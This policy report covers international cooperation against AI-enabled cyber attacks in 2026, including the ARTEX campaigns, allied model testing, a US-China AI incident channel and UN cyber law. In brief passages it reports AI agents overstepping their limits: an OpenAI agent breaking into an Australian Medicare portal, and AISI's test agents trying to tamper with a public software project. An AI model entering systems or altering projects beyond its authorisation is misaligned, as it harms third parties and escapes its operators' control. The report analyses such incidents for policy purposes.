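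NATO members agreed in 2024 to set up an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre, and many of them practise together at Locked Shields, an annual exercise run from Estonia. Both were created to deal with cyber attacks in general, but they could also help a member hit by an AI-enabled one.

### The autumn 2026 attacks

The ARTEX attacks tested these arrangements because the same software appeared in many countries within weeks. The public warnings came out one at a time.

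| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 October | The European Commission detects an attack on its systems |
| 5 November | CERT-EU, the response team for EU bodies, warns about ARTEX |
| 13 November | The FBI publishes its ARTEX advisory |
| 19 November | The Commission confirms the October attack |
| 24 November | The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
| 26 November | The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions becomes public |
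| 30 November | CISA issues an alert, and Canada discloses attacks on its networks |

CERT-EU said in its warning that it had seen AI-driven activity against the bodies it protects, very probably involving ARTEX, and that the tool's public availability would attract more attackers. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool, but declining to name it. The Commission spoke publicly four weeks after detecting the attack, and only after Politico had reported it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026), Politico reported that the affected systems included one that staff use for payslips. The Commission had informed the affected teams and the EU's data protection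 supervisor.

CERT-EU issued its public warning three weeks before the attack on the British department became known. It isn't clear whether the warning could have helped, because Britain has not said which tool the attackers used or when they got in. British agencies may also have heard from their European counterparts privately. The FBI has traced the use of ARTEX back to at least August, so even the first of these public warnings came at least two months after the attacks began.

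Allied governments show some signs of coordination. Martin reports that the NCSC used the term "agentic offensive frameworks" on 24 November. Six days later CISA used the same term in its alert, which named ARTEX and four other tools. Both agencies said much the same thing about the tools, that they make attacks faster and more numerous but not new. The agencies may have worked this out together, or CISA may have read the NCSC's post. CISA, Canada and the British prime minister all spoke publicly about AI-enabled attacks on 30 November, but the prime minister was answering questions from a parliamentary committee, so the shared date may be a coincidence.

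A joint advisory would have let defenders compare their records with one combined list of traces, but several governments would have had to agree on the wording while attacks were going on. Separate warnings were probably the better choice in early November, when speed mattered most. By the end of the month, a joint advisory made more sense because the agencies had seen more incidents and some of their evidence may have overlapped. For example, Canadian and FBI reports both described intrusions that took under three hours.

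### Secrecy, access and dependence

Classification limits cooperation even among close allies. The NSA uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models. It can discuss the results with GCHQ, but it is unlikely to share them with all ten members of a network of mostly civilian institutes. A member such as Kenya or Japan may therefore help develop test methods without learning how the most dangerous models performed.

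Access to models is just as uneven. Britain has an understanding with Washington that AISI can test American models before release. This followed a dispute in September, when the White House asked companies to withhold them. The other members have no such public assurance, which may be why the hacking part of the joint exercise used only open-weight models, which everyone could run. The choice was fair to the smaller institutes, but it left out closed models, which tend to reach new levels of hacking skill first.

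Allies also depend on American companies for intelligence. Anthropic discovered the GTG-1002 campaign, and Amazon, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Huntress supplied much of what is known about the ARTEX campaigns. These companies have customers worldwide and good commercial reasons to warn them, but they choose what to publish and which government to tell first. When attackers run open-weight models on their own machines, no AI company can read the prompts, so the evidence has to come from victims, decoys and seized servers. Agencies in many countries can collect this evidence, so smaller allies have more to contribute.

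The American government can also cut off help to its allies. On 22 June, when the Five Eyes agencies urged defenders to use AI, a Commerce Department order was still keeping Anthropic's two strongest models from allied governments.

Most countries are outside all of these arrangements. The Network has one African member and none from Latin America or the Middle East. India is not a member, though it hosted a summit in February 2026 at which the Network planned to meet. The 2023 guidelines had a wider group of authors than the 2026 statements. Anyone can read the public advice, but a country without its own testing institute gets little else. This is a problem for the allies too, because attackers can take over badly defended machines in one country and use them against another.

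The joint statements and institute agreements do not oblige anybody to act, so a company can ignore the five actions in the June statement without breaking a rule. Binding rules exist mainly inside the European Union. Under its NIS2 directive, operators of essential services must send the national authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and those authorities must inform other affected member states where appropriate. The duty applies whether or not the attacker used AI. The Five Eyes have no equivalent that covers all five countries.

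### Has shared testing changed any decisions?

The best evidence that government testing changes behaviour comes from individual institutes. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that AISI's Zero Energy results in December 2026 led the NCSC to tell British organisations to reassess their cyber risk. The NCSC published its advice on the same day as AISI's results. Both bodies belong to the British government, so this example does not show one government acting on another's tests.

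The evidence that sharing test results *between* governments has changed decisions is mostly indirect. When Britain announced its pact with Australia, it cited AISI's research on hacking skills as a reason for urgency. The Five Eyes statement's reference to "months" may also reflect British and American tests, since the NCSC and the NSA both signed it and both work with the testing institutes. But the statement doesn't mention any tests, and the agencies could have reached the same view from the companies' own announcements.

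Decisions that changed because of a partner's results are harder to find. The American and British institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and the companies released both. Their assessment of Kimi K3 showed defenders what to expect, but the institutes had no power over its developer. The joint exercise on agents probably influenced the Network's later guidance, which covers several of the same problems. Neither the report on the exercise nor AISI's accounts of the Network's later meetings gives an example of a government acting differently because of a shared result.

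Some of the evidence of this cooperation may be secret. If the NSA told GCHQ that a coming model could break a particular product, and British officials patched it, neither would announce it. But governments could, without exposing anyone, publish how many warnings based on model tests they had passed to allies, how long before a model's release the warnings arrived, and how many led to a patch or a change in safeguards.

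UK AISI reports that the French member of the Network advises evaluators with little time or money to establish, before testing, which decision the work will inform, who will make it and which results would change the next step. If the institutes recorded those answers before each joint test and published them afterwards, outsiders could check whether the decision had changed.

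## Can rival states cooperate on it?

The United States and China break into each other's networks, and both want AI models that make this easier. In February 2024, American agencies warned that Chinese state hackers were hiding in power and water systems to be able to disrupt them during a conflict. In October 2025, China accused the NSA of attacking its national time centre. An agreement to limit AI-enabled attacks would therefore restrict operations that both governments value.

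Comparing tests is also awkward, because a realistic hacking test shows what its designers find difficult and may contain a technique that their own government uses. If a government shares even just the result that its best model can't get past a certain defence, a rival learns which defence to install.

Each side also doubts the other's motives. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). American agencies are unlikely to explain to China how American models work, because they accuse Chinese companies of copying those models through distillation.

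### Interests that rivals share

Criminals attack companies in both the United States and China, so the two governments share an interest in stopping them. In November 2023, a ransomware attack on the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, disrupted trading in US government debt. But this shared interest has limits, because a government may tolerate criminals who attack only its rivals.

Governments have less reason to tolerate AI agents that nobody controls. An agent that strays from its task may enter a system in any country if it looks useful, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. A Chinese company's agent could enter an American hospital's network, and the Chinese government would gain nothing from it.

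Rivals also want to avoid mistaking a third party's attack for an act of war by the other. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders entered American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the attack to two Californian teenagers and an Israeli. AI makes this mistake easier to make. Anyone can download ARTEX, which comes from China and mostly runs Chinese models, so a gang in another country can use it and leave evidence that points to China.

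### What they could share safely

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined the risks that joint work with a rival would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They concluded that rivals could cooperate most easily on common procedures and on ways of verifying claims about AI systems. They considered joint testing and shared infrastructure harder, but did not rule them out.

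The paper lists standards for reporting AI incidents among the easier subjects for cooperation and warns that cyber tests may expose secrets. It doesn't assess vulnerability data. The table applies the paper's criteria to the information that matters most for AI-enabled attacks and combines the two questions about capabilities.

| Information | Would it improve a rival's AI? | Would it reveal secrets? | Could a rival misuse it? |
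|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a reportable incident | No | Hardly | By slanting the definition |
| Detailed report of an incident | Perhaps, if it includes the agent's methods | Yes, about the victim | Yes, until the victim has fixed the weakness |
| General advice on testing | Hardly | No | Hardly |
| Actual hacking tests, and ways to get the best from a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flaw that has a patch | Hardly | Hardly | Against users who haven't updated |
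| Flaw that has no patch | Perhaps, as a test or training example | Yes | Yes, against every user |

Governments could deal with the risk in incident reports by splitting each report in two. The first alert needs to contain little more than the internet addresses the agent is using and confirmation that its owner is stopping it. The second report can give the details after the victim has repaired the damage.

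General advice on testing is already public, so China can use the allied institutes' recommendations without joining their network. The tests themselves are harder to share. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure environments that keep test data private. These might eventually let one country test another's model without either side seeing the other's material, but both would have to trust the software.

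Unpatched software flaws are the least suitable information for rival states to exchange directly. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found in 2023 that these reports also reach bodies linked to Chinese intelligence. American agencies have their own procedure for keeping some flaws secret. Rivals can avoid part of this problem by reporting flaws to whoever maintains the software. China and the United States use much of the same open-source code, so a patch to that code protects both.

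### The American and Chinese incident channel

The American and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on AI risks in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. In November 2024, the two presidents nevertheless agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

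The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and officials began discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 20 September, American and Chinese negotiators met in New York. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

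The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council followed a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In both, the countries agree to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and to set up a separate channel for incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on that term. But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably matters little, since both governments mean the same technology.

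The announcements left out most of the details the channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify an alert, or what information the countries would share. In mid-November, it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

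Outside experts have suggested different thresholds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge proposed that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal had happened in China, Triolo's threshold would have covered it, but Chan's probably would not. A low threshold, however, might bury important alerts among trivial ones.

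Triolo also said both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. In the Medicare case, a channel between governments would have made little difference until OpenAI noticed the breach.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, and preparations run through the two countries' economic and trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The dialogue is therefore led by senior officials who already meet regularly, but it is also tied to the two countries' trade disputes. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the disputes over chips and export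 controls remained unresolved when the presidents met on 19 November.

The next exchange was due in November. On the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This would go beyond a hotline, though general advice would be much safer to share than actual cyber tests. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The presidents' meeting eight days earlier was a separate event.

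Bessent did report one result from the presidents' meeting. He said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which actions count as major or how much human involvement is enough. Both questions are difficult for cyber operations. A person might approve a campaign against a power company and leave every later step to an AI agent, and either government could claim this met the agreement.

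### What earlier hotlines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake the flights for an attack. Soviet leaders could check his explanation against what the aircraft did.

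In 2013, the United States and Russia added arrangements for cyber incidents, including a phone line between senior officials. The Obama administration used the cyber channel in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. It is hard to tell whether the warning had any effect.

China and the United States have had a defence hotline since 2008. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" before an emergency. Regular contact between the two countries' technical staff would help, because they could exchange warnings about small incidents without waiting for a minister to take a call.

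A rival's denial is also weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government finds an agent in its power grid and thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival sent it deliberately. If an innocent rival would always deny this and a guilty one would deny it 90% of the time, a denial lowers the chance of a deliberate attack only to 47%. Now suppose the rival identifies the agent's addresses, hands over records and shuts it down within an hour. If an innocent rival would do this 90% of the time and a guilty one 10%, the chance falls to 10%. An AI incident channel will therefore calm a crisis much better if the people using it can get a company to stop an agent and provide its records.

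### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015, exactly 11 years before the White House announced the AI channel, Presidents Obama and Xi made a more specific promise, that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks to give its companies a competitive advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, which both intended to continue. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for resolving problems with requests for assistance.

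No joint body judged whether they kept the promise, so most of the public evidence came from American companies and agencies. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to fewer than ten. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also pointed to China's military reforms and American pressure as possible causes. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported new attempts against American technology and drug companies within weeks of the agreement. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. China denied stealing commercial secrets.

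Investigators could count break-ins, but whether a break-in violated the promise depended on its purpose. A stolen aircraft design could help an air force or a manufacturer, and the victim's records rarely show which one the thief stole it for. An agreement about AI-enabled attacks would have a similar weakness if it banned them only for certain purposes.

Still, the agreement may have done some good for a time. A government has a reason to keep a promise if

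p × L > g

Here g is what a state gains by cheating, p is the chance that it is caught, and L is what it loses if caught. If L is five times g, p has to exceed 20% to deter cheating. The United States had raised both p and L before the summit. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, which showed that it could identify individuals, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. The September 2026 announcement includes no penalty for failing to send a warning. Widely available tools like ARTEX lower p because many different attackers using them leave the same traces.

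### Whether UN rules reach AI agents

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. All UN members have since endorsed them. The norms are voluntary and don't mention AI, but they apply to whatever technology a state uses, so a state that directs an AI agent to damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime breaks them.

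These norms fit accidents less well. The norm on critical infrastructure covers intentional damage that a state causes or knowingly supports. Under another, states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. When a company has not noticed what its AI agent is doing, its government normally doesn't know either. Other norms are more useful for accidents. Under these, states should respond to requests for help when an attack from their territory affects another country's critical infrastructure, report vulnerabilities responsibly and discourage the spread of malicious tools.

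In 2026, a permanent UN forum called the Global Mechanism took over the discussion of these norms from a working group that had finished in July 2025. It includes every member state and decides by consensus, so any one country can block a new rule. More than 100 states have also joined a UN directory of official contacts for cyber incidents. A country without a direct line to the US or Chinese government could use the directory to report a stray AI agent.

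The UN **cybercrime convention** would be legally binding on countries that join it. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states, including China and Russia, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The European Union also signed, but the United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. Members must make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without permission, and must help each other collect electronic evidence. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use the rules on evidence to pursue critics abroad.

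A person who orders an agent to break into a bank clearly falls under the convention. A company whose agent breaks in while looking for statistics may not, because the offence requires intent. National laws can go further. The convention also covers people who distribute hacking tools, if they made the tools primarily for crime and intend others to use them for crime. ARTEX's developer says he published it for legitimate testing, so a prosecutor would have difficulty proving a criminal purpose.

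Britain and France started the **Pall Mall Process** in February 2024 to limit the misuse of commercial hacking tools, such as spyware that companies sell to governments. In April 2025, more than 20 states supported a voluntary code of practice on how governments should buy, use and regulate such tools. China and Russia have not joined the process. The code fits the paid edition of ARTEX better than the free one, which has no seller to regulate. The code also fits general-purpose models poorly, because most customers don't buy them for hacking. But a version with weaker cyber safeguards that a developer sells to vetted customers is much closer to a commercial hacking tool. The participants could clarify whether the code covers such versions.

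### Who is responsible when an agent acts without orders?

A government is not automatically responsible for what a private company does. The main guide is a set of articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these, a state is responsible for its own agencies, and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It can also become responsible by adopting someone else's conduct as its own. An AI agent is not a legal person, so lawyers must look at who operated it. OpenAI ran the Medicare agent for its own research, and no published evidence suggests that the US government directed it. Australia would therefore have a stronger case against the company than against the United States.

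In AISI's July tests, its AI agents tried to tamper with a public software project. AISI is part of a British government department, and under the articles a state remains responsible when an agency exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The articles were not written for software, but it would be odd to excuse a state because its software, rather than an employee, had disobeyed. This suggests that governments take on more legal risk by running dangerous tests themselves than by leaving them to companies.

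Responsibility also requires the breach of an international obligation, and governments disagree about whether a harmless break-in breaches one. Britain maintains that international law has no specific rule of sovereignty that forbids cyber operations, while France and the African Union think sovereignty protects computer systems. Because AISI found no real-world harm, its agents probably broke no international rule on Britain's view, but they may have broken one on the view of France and the African Union.

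A government might also be at fault for failing to prevent harm from its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that states must not knowingly allow others to use their territory to violate other states' rights. The African Union treats such a duty as binding in cyberspace, while Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet established a specific rule. Where the duty applies, it usually depends on what the government knew. A law that makes companies report incidents would therefore also help victims abroad, because a government that has received a report cannot claim ignorance.

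International law permits countermeasures, which would otherwise be illegal, only against a state that is responsible for a wrong. If a private company's AI agent gets out of control and breaks into another country's systems, the victim can block its traffic and demand help, but it can't lawfully retaliate against the company's government for the intrusion itself.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get rival states to agree on some common rules in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The leaders will meet in Manchester that November, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails to keep people in control of AI (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The compact would call for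 human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director had written to Burnham the day before to warn that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. The compact is therefore mainly about controlling AI, and would help against cyber attacks by making stray agents easier to stop and report. It would do little about criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines.

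The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India, the European Union and the African Union, so an agreement there would reach much further than one among allies. In November 2015, less than two months after Obama and Xi's promise, the G20 leaders endorsed the same ban on commercial cyber theft. Their endorsement helped spread the rule, but they did not create a way to check compliance or enforce it.

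President Trump's opposition is an obstacle. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). But the compact's reported contents include measures the White House already supports at home, such as the outside audits in its September accord and incident reporting by AI companies. Britain may get further if it asks each government to make its own arrangements and tell the others about them, without creating a new international regulator.

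Britain is also working with smaller groups. In October it renewed an agreement with Canada to share information about frontier AI risks and explore coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In September it announced a partnership with the US military on AI and autonomy, which could make China more suspicious of a British plan, even though Britain presents the two as compatible. A London meeting expected on 4 December 2026 should give an early sign of who is willing to take part.

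### What could be verified

Governments can test whether a channel works, as American and Soviet operators did with their hotline every hour. Washington and Beijing could send test alerts and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can stop an AI agent. They can also check whether the other country has a law on reporting incidents. But they can't assume that a lack of reports means nothing has happened, because a company may have missed an incident or its government may have kept it secret.

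Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of power, but it is much harder to tell what the computers inside are doing. A defender and an attacker can use the same model to search the same code for flaws, and the computers would look the same from outside. Bucknall and colleagues discuss ways to verify how much computing a developer has used, but consider the methods immature. They also warn that inspectors might learn about a site's security, and that a country could hide a weakness in a verification tool to fake its own compliance. Developing the tool in public and paying people to find its faults would reduce that risk.

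Their comparison with the Open Skies Treaty suggests a more modest approach. Under that treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew in advance how much the other could see. An AI developer might similarly prove one agreed claim, such as that it ran a particular test and reported the score accurately, without opening its model to a rival state. The proof would not reveal whether the government had a second, secret model. No comparable method exists for the reported agreement on military AI, since even full records might show only that a person had clicked "approve".

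The major powers disagree about how much checking there should be. The Trump administration accepts direct warnings and exchanges of good practice but opposes global regulation. President Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. His government wants the UN to have the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), but it could still reject inspections. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that China also criticised "closed" groups when asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries.

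The European Union could receive incident reports from American and Chinese companies under its AI Act, without either government's agreement. If companies comply, these reports would help the Commission check what the two governments tell each other, although they would not cover secret military models.

Most other countries are not part of the dialogue between the United States and China and have no advanced models of their own to test. According to The Daily Jagran, China has offered some of them help with AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS, a group of emerging economies. Open-source models would let a ministry check its own systems without depending on an American company, but attackers can use them too. Neither the United States nor China has said whether it would warn another country if an alert on their channel concerned a threat to that country's networks.
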